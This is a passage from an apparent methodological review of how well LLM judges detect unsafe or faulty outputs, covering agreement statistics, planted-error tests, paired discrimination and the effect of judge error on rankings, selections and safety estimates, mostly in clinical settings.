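Some kinds of unsafe reply are much easier to recognize than others. In the psychosis study discussed earlier, researchers wrote 16 user messages based on published descriptions of patients and collected replies from four models. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated a delusion, which gave 448 judgments. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training. The raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.80, and they settled their differences by discussion.

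Kappa with this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, so combining them did no better than using Gemini alone.

Of the seven questions, agreement was highest on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, where Gemini matched the consensus perfectly (kappa 1.00) and the panel scored 0.97. It was lowest on whether the reply encouraged or expanded on the delusion, where the panel scored 0.34. With only 64 replies per question, that lowest score is uncertain by 0.2 or more in either direction. Still, agreement was weakest on some of the most dangerous behaviour. In one reply, Llama told a user who believed hostile forces were trying to kill them to consider building a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". A judge could do well overall by checking for referrals and still miss replies like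 this one.

Like accuracy, kappa doesn't show whether the judges missed unsafe replies or raised false alarms. Every message also came from a user with symptoms of psychosis, so the study did not test how often the judges would raise false alarms in ordinary conversations.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found a similar but narrower gap. They compared a Qwen3 judge with trained annotators on simulated conversations, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

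| What the judge assessed | Annotators with one another | Judge with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the user to support | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Confirming a delusion | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Enabling harm | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Agreement on enabling harm was 0.72, again lower than on directing the user to support, but high enough to suggest that judges can assess subtler harms if the instructions are clear. The judge did much worse on four measures of empathy, with alphas between 0.31 and 0.55, but the annotators also disagreed about these.

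### Choosing a judge by its recall on severe harm

Developers can use recall to choose a judge as well as to report its performance. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a medical benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that plants malicious instructions in a user's question or in documents that a model reads. The judge rates the harm in each response from 0 to 4. The researchers compared three candidate judges on 150 human-labelled cases.

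| Judge | Recall on severe harm | Rank correlation with people | Severity error | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 91.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 100% |

Mixtral had higher recall, but they chose Qwen because it ranked cases more like people did, made smaller errors in rating severity and always returned output in the required format. This was a reasonable choice. The three recall figures could come from as few as 12 severe cases, of which Mixtral would have missed two and Qwen three. If the set was that small, a difference of one case is no reason to prefer Mixtral.

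The advantage in formatting did not last in the benchmark itself, where only 72.8% of Qwen's 8,515 verdicts on attacks were valid. The main results cautiously count invalid verdicts as unsafe, so formatting failures alone produce an average harm rate of about 27%. Lee, Jang and Choi also report results without the invalid verdicts, and these are probably a better guide to how often the attacks caused harm.

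The choice of judge also affected the results for severe harm. On attacks hidden in documents, Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with Llama on whether a response was severely harmful in 78.5% of cases, and with a smaller Qwen model in 75.0%. Qwen 2.5 72B's ranking of 13 models by severe harm correlated at 0.86 with Llama's, but at only 0.46 with the smaller Qwen model's.

### The two steps of MedJUDGE

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, propose a set of tests that a judge should pass before anyone uses it in medicine. The first step, alignment verification, checks whether irrelevant features affect its scores:

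- Changing the order of the content should change scores by less than 5%.
- Changing the scoring scale should also change them by less than 5%, after converting the scores to a common scale.
- Among answers of similar quality, the correlation between score and length should be below 0.2.

A judge that fails any of these tests should not advance. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe the thresholds as starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks.

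The second step, safety validation, covers five weaknesses that a consistent judge could still have. The last column shows how many of the 49 healthcare studies in the review tested for each.

| Weakness | Test | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Equivalent cases with a different race, gender or social status | 1 |
| Poor severity calibration | Cases with known errors, from minor to life-threatening | 0 |
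| Preference for its own model family | The same text under different models' names | 2 |
| Instability over time | New tests after guidelines or models change | 0 |
| Poor transfer between specialties | Cases from each relevant specialty | 2 |

How much testing a judge needs depends on what it is for. The framework classes research and teaching as low risk, work that a person will check before clinical use as moderate risk, and anything that directly informs patient care as high risk. For moderate-risk and high-risk uses, developers should not deploy a judge until they have tested it for every weakness the framework rates as critical, including the first three in the table. High-risk uses also require an outside audit of the tests for bias.

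The framework sets no minimum recall for unsafe responses. A judge that labels every response safe would pass the whole first step and other consistency tests. If 1% of responses are unsafe, it would also easily meet the framework's limit on a system's overall error rate, which is 5% for high-risk uses. The severity calibration test is the most direct way to expose such a judge, but it requires cases whose errors the tester already knows.

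## Testing judges with planted errors

To test whether a judge catches errors, a tester can verify that an item is correct, plant one error in a copy, and have the judge assess the two versions separately. Experts don't have to label the faulty copies, because the tester already knows what is wrong with each one. Other copies get only harmless edits, such as a different order of fields, to check that the judge responds to errors and not to editing in general. Software engineers have used the same idea for decades in "mutation testing", where they plant bugs in a working program to see whether their tests catch them.

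### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty items that a judge flags minus the share of their correct versions that it flags:

paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty version flagged − pairs with only the correct version flagged) / all pairs

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty items a judge flags minus the share of correct versions it flags. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. Suppose a judge flags 90 of 100 faulty items. If it also flags 5 of the 100 correct versions, its paired discrimination is 0.85, and if it flags 90 of them, the score is 0. Its recall is 0.90 in both cases.

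The formula equals recall + specificity − 1 if specificity is measured on the correct versions of the same items. The items must match because judges flag some kinds of item more often than others, whether or not the items contain an error.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a real example of a judge that flags almost everything. The test used 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted error each, all from an AI agent handling refunds at a simulated customer-support desk. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall of 0.99 was the highest of the five judges in the study, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

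A judge can also change its verdict in the wrong direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to write pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A small Qwen model judged 493 pairs. It faulted only the violating response in 37.7% of them and only the satisfying one in 17.8%. The difference between these rates, its paired discrimination, was about 0.20.

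### Errors outside the judge's view

Many judges of AI agents read only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four of Mohammadi's six types of error left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent could refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. These judges receive the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, so they are equally likely to flag either. Their expected paired discrimination is zero, however capable the model is. They can detect such an error only with more information, such as the agent's steps or access to the order records.

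A judge can flag errors that it has no way of detecting, so recall alone can be misleading. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read only requests and replies, which did not reveal these errors, but it still flagged 34 to 76% of them, depending on the type. It was reacting to the kind of request, and it also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. When Mohammadi repeated the test on the same input with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these errors fell to 20–26%. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

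### Unsafe actions in patients' records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri applied this method to AI agents that work with electronic health records. The agents look up laboratory results, record vital signs and order medication, tests and referrals in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct trajectories (step-by-step records of how an agent handled a task). Each had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each and 60 with harmless edits. Six open-weight models judged all 669 trajectories under eight conditions, producing 32,112 verdicts.

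The conditions differed in what the judges read and how they were asked to assess it. Each type of information in the table includes the types above it, and the figures are averages over the six judges.

| Information added | Instruction | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Most harmful errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | Overall verdict | −0.01 | 0.01 | 11% | 56% |
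| Task and final answer | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.00 | 21% | 54% |
| Agent's tool calls | Overall verdict | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0% | 44% |
| Agent's tool calls | Check each step | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0% | 39% |
| Data from the records | Check each step | 0.81 | 0.68 | 3% | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning | Overall verdict | 0.80 | 0.69 | 8% | 8% |
| Agent's reasoning | Check each step | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |
| Agent's reasoning | Safety checklist | 0.83 | 0.65 | 3% | 6% |

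The judges in the first row could not tell faulty trajectories from correct ones. They missed only 11% of the most harmful errors, but they also flagged 56% of the correct trajectories. All 12 of the most harmful errors were of types that leave the final answer unchanged, so the judges must have flagged roughly 89% of the correct versions of those trajectories too. Errors that did change the answer were no easier to detect, probably because a wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't check it.

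When given the tool calls (the agent's requests to the records system), the judges missed none of the most harmful errors but still flagged around 40% of correct trajectories. Adding the system's responses raised paired discrimination by another 0.39 overall and cut false alarms to 7%. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, changing paired discrimination by at most 0.10.

Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported clinical values by 0.18. The reasoning may have made wrong values more convincing, but the study did not test this. Some judges also identified errors without acting on them. Nine of the 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed stated that the reported value contradicted the record. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might fix some of these misses.

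The next table shows the share of each error type that the judges flagged when given the full trajectory, alongside the rule-based checker's results.

| Error | Cases | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
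| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

These recall figures overstate how well the judges detect some types of error. The average judge flagged 95% of trajectories with a skipped laboratory check, but paired discrimination for this type was at most 0.74. The judges must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of these trajectories, compared with 6% of correct trajectories overall.

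Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect. The majority vote did worse on them than the average judge, because most judges tended to miss the same cases. Combining all six judges raised overall paired discrimination only from 0.81 for the best single judges to about 0.85.

The rule-based checker added more, because it caught the types of error that the judges tended to miss. The checker, a majority of the judges, or both caught 97% of the errors. The remaining 3% were all misreported values, and made up about a fifth of that type. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of all errors but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks.

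The 97% is probably an overestimate, because several of the planted errors break rules that the checker was built to enforce. The checker raised no false alarms in the test only because a trajectory had to pass it to count as correct. A hospital that used the combination would need to measure its false alarms on other trajectories.

The choice of judge depends on how serious false alarms are. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B had the highest paired discrimination, at 0.81. gpt-oss 120B had the highest recall, catching 96% of errors, but it also flagged 14% of correct trajectories, and its paired discrimination was 0.77. Medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B had a paired discrimination of 0.73 and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five judges caught. If 1% of trajectories contained an error, only a quarter of even the strongest judge's flags would be correct.

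When the judges assessed a 10% sample again, they gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time.

The results for the most harmful errors are the least certain. There were only 12, and Ghafouri assigned their severity by rule, without clinician review. Five judges missed none of them, and the study gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0% for their miss rates. That interval is too narrow, because resampling a set with no misses can't produce one. An exact interval would run up to 26%. Nine of the 12 were overdoses, and 32 of the 34 correct trajectories with medication orders were scripts written for the test instead of real agent runs. We therefore know little about how well judges catch overdoses in an agent's own work.

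### Omissions in clinical notes

An omission is harder to detect than a wrong statement because it leaves no text for a judge to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues measured the difference with 500 pairs of clinical notes. They changed one note of each pair, removing a fact in 298 pairs and adding or altering one in the other 202. The judge read each note along with the consultation transcript.

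The study also uses the term "paired discrimination", but defines it as the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and 0 on Ghafouri's. For a judge that gives a single yes/no verdict, this measure equals 0.5 plus half of Ghafouri's. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

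Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of every kind. Two methods that break the task into smaller checks worked better. Both list the facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contains each one. The first method does this in separate steps and flags a note if any critical fact is missing, while the second does everything in one prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
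|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Separate steps for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about $0.05 per note and the separate steps cost $0.45, but only the separate steps identify the missing fact. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate steps on all ten.

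When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of the facts but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact.

Even these methods missed most omissions. They almost always failed when a fact missing from one section of the note still appeared in another, such as a finding left out of the examination section but included in the assessment. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. Some of these notes may be adequate for a careful reader, so this failure is less worrying than overlooking a fact that is absent from the whole note.

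The difficulty with catching omissions may be specific to machines. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors, so omissions were not much harder for them to catch, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with LLM judges.

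### Paraphrased and corrupted answers

Some tests compare average scores instead of counting flags. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DongYuan*, tested a judge that grades diagnoses of digestive disorders combining Chinese and Western medicine. They started with answers that experts had validated and produced two sets. One contained paraphrases with the same meaning, and the other contained fluent versions with wrong medical terms or relationships. They then calculated how far the judge's average score fell:

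score drop = (average for paraphrases − average for corrupted answers) / average for paraphrases

The overall drop was 38.3%, just below the 40% threshold the researchers had set for strong error detection, but they still describe the judge's sensitivity as strong. The drop was 47.0% on the criterion for invented content but only 29.7% on clinical safety and efficacy, where the planted errors included subtle contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment).

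An average drop in score does not show how many errors the judge noticed. Suppose the judge gives every paraphrase 10 points. An average drop of 38% could mean that it gives every corrupted answer 6.2 points, or that it gives 38% of them 0 and the other 62% 10. A cut-off of 7 would catch every error in the first case and miss 62% of them in the second. Reporting the share of corrupted answers below a cut-off, along with the share of paraphrases below it, would distinguish the two cases.

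### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planting a valid error is difficult. In Chen and colleagues' test on scientific claims, human annotators did not confirm the intended effect of 42 of the 288 edits meant to change the correct verdict. Of 190 edits meant to be harmless, only 96 were usable. Many of the failures came from padding a sentence with phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim of its own. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the notes repeated the fact elsewhere or no longer read naturally.

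An edit can also break more than the tester intended. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) describes a test in which one edit to a trading record broke two rules but the answer key listed only one, so a judge that correctly reported the other was marked wrong. Xue then built new tasks with zero, one or two planted errors. In five of six comparisons, the judges were less likely to report a given error when a second one was present. The median drop in recall across all six was 0.27. Real failures often involve several errors, so tests with single errors may overstate recall.

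Planted errors may also be easy to spot because they fit poorly into the text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into research papers. People who checked 50 of these contradictions found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, so a reviewing system might notice the poor fit instead of the contradiction. Easy errors also do little to separate good judges from mediocre ones. In *C2-Faith* (2026), all three judges caught the same 79.8% of the errors planted in chains of reasoning, so their results could differ only on the remaining fifth.

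Judges have done worse on some natural errors than on planted ones. Mohammadi had a model work as the support agent for 60 runs, and automatic checks found errors in 13. In every case the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 44 of 50 planted errors of this type but only 6 of the agent's 13. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the planted versions had.

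Fox and colleagues tested their methods on 261 clinical notes that commercial AI scribes had drafted from consultations. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 and found no problem in the other 174. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission, up from 36.9% in the planted test, but its false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been omissions that the panel missed, but the real notes were also less complete in general, so a cut-off chosen on carefully completed notes was too strict. With a cut-off chosen on the real notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others.

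## Effects of judge error on rankings, selections and conclusions

People use an LLM judge's verdicts to rank systems, to choose the best of several answers to one prompt, and to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that are unsafe. An error can distort one of these results without affecting another. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to every score on a 100-point scale. Systems stay in the right order, and the best answer to each prompt still has the highest score. But if a score of 70 or more counts as acceptable, answers that should have scored 60 to 69 also pass, so the acceptance rate is too high.

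| Judge's error | Ranking of systems | Choice of best answer | Absolute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every score | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wrong |
| Is more generous on some prompts | Unchanged if all systems answer the same prompts | Unchanged | Usually wrong |
| Favours one system's answers | Can be wrong | Can be wrong if systems compete | Wrong for that system |
| Makes random errors | Right with enough prompts | Often wrong | Often wrong |

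Random errors matter less for rankings than for selections, because a ranking averages scores over thousands of prompts, while a choice between four answers depends on only four scores. Averaging does not remove the effect of random errors on a rate calculated from labels. By the formula used earlier for diagnostic recall, a judge that gets a random 5% of labels wrong will flag about 6% of responses as unsafe when the true figure is 1%.

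### Rankings that held with another judge

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested groups of AI agents that each hold part of a patient's information, some of it false. The agents have to combine their information into one account of the patient. A judge checks which facts the account contains, and the score is the share of true facts kept and false facts left out. Three judges scored seven settings, including three that used ReGround, a method that resolves conflicting evidence first.

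| Setting | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Qwen3-235B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, reliable information | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with ReGround | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o with ReGround | 0.730 | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B with ReGround | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, standard | 0.443 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-32B, standard | 0.424 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
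| GPT-4o, standard | 0.280 | 0.223 | 0.219 |

All three judges ranked the settings in the same order. Two judges' scores for the same case differed by about 0.13 on average, but most of that difference cancelled out over the hundreds of cases in each setting. The test was also fairly easy, because only one pair of neighbouring settings differed by less than 0.06.

The size of the improvement was less stable than the order. ReGround raised GPT-4o's score by 0.45 with GPT-4o as the judge and by 0.51 with Qwen3-235B, because GPT-4o gave the weaker accounts higher scores than Qwen3-235B did. Two people also labelled 200 facts. The appendix shows that their kappa with each other was 0.84, although the main text gives this figure as their kappa with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's kappas with the two people were 0.76 and 0.68.

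A ranking can also stay the same when scores shift by a large amount. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that search one author's writings for the evidence needed to answer a question. On a sample of 419 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers an average of 10.5 points higher than Qwen3.5 did, on a scale from 0 to 100, but Wu and colleagues report that both judges ranked the systems in the same order.

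The shift would matter when comparing scores from different judges. In the main test, Qwen3.5 gave 69.1 to the leading search system, HippoRAG2, and 59.9 to a simpler one. Adding 10.5 points would raise the simpler system's score to 70.4, above HippoRAG2's.

Wu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two judges' scores, 98.6% of which were within one point of each other, as evidence that the order of the systems held. Both figures describe scores for single answers, and agreement within one point is easy to reach on the original 0-to-3 scale. Each system's average score under both judges is more direct evidence of the order.

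Judge error is most likely to change rankings when it differs between systems. In the hospital study discussed earlier, o3-mini ranked below GPT-4o with one judge and above it with another.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often use best-of-n selection, where a model writes several answers and they keep the one a judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable.

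Landesberg measures how much the judge's choices help with a figure called recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best answers − quality of random choices)

Recovery is a judge's improvement over random choice in the average reference score of the selected answers, as a percentage of the improvement from perfect choice. For example, suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90, so a judge whose choices average 0.82 has a recovery of about 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

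A judge's scores can correlate highly with the deserved scores overall and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Suppose the answers to an easy question deserve 84, 86, 88 and 90, and the answers to a hard one deserve 24, 26, 28 and 30. A judge that gives 87 to every answer to the easy question and 27 to every answer to the hard one has a correlation of 0.997 with the deserved scores. The correlation is high because the deserved scores differ much more between the two questions than among the answers to each one.

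To remove this effect, Landesberg subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and correlates what is left. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 (0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)).

Landesberg suggests that overall correlation can still be appropriate for ranking systems. But if every system answers the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel out in system rankings too. The judge in the example above would give every system the same average. It is safer to check whether the judge ranks systems in the same order as the reference labels.

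Ties made GPT-5's choices worse. The model used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. A judge with this many ties can still help rule out weak answers, but it can't identify the best one.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

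| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Here, ranking the five judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. With so few judges this may be luck, but it suggests that overall correlation can help to choose between judges that score the same answers.

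It is much less useful for comparing results from different test sets. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the candidates, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the original four apart. Testers therefore need candidates that are as similar in quality as those the judge will face in practice.

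Converting the scores to a better scale doesn't solve the problem, because a conversion that preserves their order can't break ties. Across the five judges, such a conversion raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

### Comparing answers directly

Comparing answers directly can reveal differences that don't show up in separate scores. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had also scored separately. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores were tied but the reference favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

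The advantage of comparisons did not clearly extend to prompts with four answers, which require six comparisons each. On 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts with GPT-5, it was 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). But in another analysis, which used whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%.

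These results are hard to reconcile. GPT-5's 79.8% on 40 prompts is also far above its 21.0% in the main test, and Landesberg doesn't explain the gap. Comparisons look like a good choice when there are two answers, but developers choosing among four should test both methods on their own task.

### One sound answer among several faulty ones

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. They made 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy with one planted error. A judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if it scored the original higher. The best judge passed on 45.7% of pairs with errors in reasoning, 54.5% with errors in tool use and 47.5% with errors in the final report.

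Ties count as failures, so a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than a coin flip. Still, a developer who used these scores to choose between the two versions would often either pick the faulty one or have to choose at random.

The researchers then asked judges to pick the original from a set that also held four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy fell most when judges assessed the full record of an agent's steps, and less when they assessed final reports. Part of this drop is expected, since a random choice is right 50% of the time with one rival and 20% with four. The drop is therefore weak evidence that extra candidates make judges worse at picking the original. But accuracy on pairs will overstate how often a judge chooses correctly among several candidates, so a judge intended for that use should be tested on sets of the same size.

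When GPT-5.4 scored single steps instead of the whole record, its accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. In practice, nobody knows in advance which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score every step, and false alarms on sound steps could become a problem.

### A safety benefit that depended on the judge

Afrasyab tested a prompt meant to stop language models from giving overconfident medical answers when information is missing. Its instructions are to list the evidence the model has and lacks, decide whether it has enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it doesn't. Four models each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with a standard one, which gave 1,200 pairs of responses.

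The primary judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled 49.3% of responses to the standard prompt and 24.7% of responses to the new one as unsafe, a reduction of 24.7 percentage points (calculated before rounding). The 95% confidence interval of 21.8 to 27.7 points reflects uncertainty about the sample of responses but not about the judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the same responses and found a reduction of 13.1 points, well outside that interval.

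When the two judges disagreed, it was almost always the primary judge that rated the response unsafe. Of the 3,534 responses that both assessed, including some from additional tests, the primary judge alone rated 1,147 unsafe and the second judge alone rated 15 unsafe. Kappa was 0.19.

Three physicians reviewed samples of the responses without knowing the model, the prompt or either judge's verdict. In the first sample, of 120 responses, the primary judge flagged about 53 (44%), and at least two of the three physicians considered eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, so its sensitivity was 100% and its precision was 15%. Eight cases are too few to show that a judge rarely misses unsafe responses, as the earlier section on unsafe responses explains. The low precision is better supported, because it reflects about 45 false alarms.

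The second sample, of 90 responses, deliberately included many that only the primary judge had flagged. Afrasyab excluded one physician's answers, for several reasons:

- This physician labelled 87.8% of the responses unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first sample.
- The explanations for 79 of the 90 verdicts were nearly identical.
- The physician marked no responses as cut off, while the other two marked 17 and 19.

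The exclusion seems justified, and Afrasyab keeps the excluded answers available for others to check. But the exclusion removed the only reviewer whose verdicts were closer to the primary judge's. The other two physicians agreed with the second judge on all 46 disputed responses they could assess.

Neither sample contained many unsafe responses, so Afrasyab assembled a third sample of 72 to measure sensitivity better. It favoured questions with missing information and prompts that pushed models to commit to an answer. Afrasyab ignored the judges' verdicts when selecting the responses, which avoids favouring cases the judge had caught. The physicians could assess 66 of the responses. The primary judge caught all six that most physicians considered unsafe, and seven of the eight that at least one physician did. Its specificity was 0.55. Even the enriched sample had no more unsafe cases than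 the first, although the two results together are more reassuring than either alone.

False alarms alone don't explain why the primary judge found the larger benefit. By the formula for diagnostic recall, a judge that flagged every unsafe response and 45% of safe ones under both prompts would report only 55% of the true reduction in unsafe responses.

The primary judge flagged only 24.7% of responses to the new prompt, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far below the 45% in the third sample. Much of the reported benefit may therefore come from fewer false alarms. The physicians' verdicts also support this explanation. If half of the first sample came from each prompt, and all eight unsafe responses came from the standard one, the reduction in unsafe responses in that sample would be about 13 percentage points.

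Afrasyab also tested whether the judge was just rewarding the new prompt's headings, such as "evidence missing". When the prompt kept the headings but asked for a definite answer, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose to 79.8%. This rules out the headings as the explanation and shows that the instructions changed the models' behaviour. But a judge that labels almost any firm answer unsafe, even an appropriate one, would produce the same pattern.

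The second judge's 13.1 points may not be the true benefit either. It had assessed only one of the unsafe responses in the third sample, which provides almost no evidence about its sensitivity. A larger random sample from each prompt, labelled by physicians, would measure the benefit better than a third judge would.

In one additional test, the questions contained contradictory evidence, and even the direction of the new prompt's effect depended on the judge. The prompt appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash less safe according to the primary judge but not according to the second.

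But the new prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on 330 cases with enough information for a diagnosis. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini. Another LLM judge counted these diagnoses and no clinician checked them, so the exact figures are provisional.

### Repeating an analysis with a second judge

Researchers can easily rerun an analysis with another judge once they have saved a system's responses. They should keep the responses and the judge's instructions the same so they can tell whether a different result comes from the new judge. Wu and colleagues tested two answering models with two judges on the same retrieved evidence, which separates the effect of the judge from that of the model.

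The researchers should then recalculate the result their conclusion depends on. Measuring agreement between the judges is a poor substitute, as the prompting study and *Right Answers, Wrong States* illustrate in opposite ways.

| Conclusion | What to compare |
|---|---|
| System A is better than system B | The difference between A and B under each judge, with a confidence interval |
| The judge chooses good answers | The quality of each judge's choices, according to reference labels |
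| A given share of responses is unsafe | The share under each judge, and the number of responses that only one of them flags |
| A change makes a system safer | The size of the reduction under each judge |

A second judge should preferably come from a different developer, although this doesn't guarantee independent errors. If the results differ, experts can label a random sample of the disputed responses to find out which judge is right more often. They can also label some responses on which the judges agree, in case both are wrong. For a claim about a change, the sample should include responses from before and after it, since a judge's false alarm rate may differ between the two.

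Until experts have done this, a paper should report both results. The true value may still lie outside the range between them. For example, if both judges overstate a benefit, the true benefit is smaller than either result.
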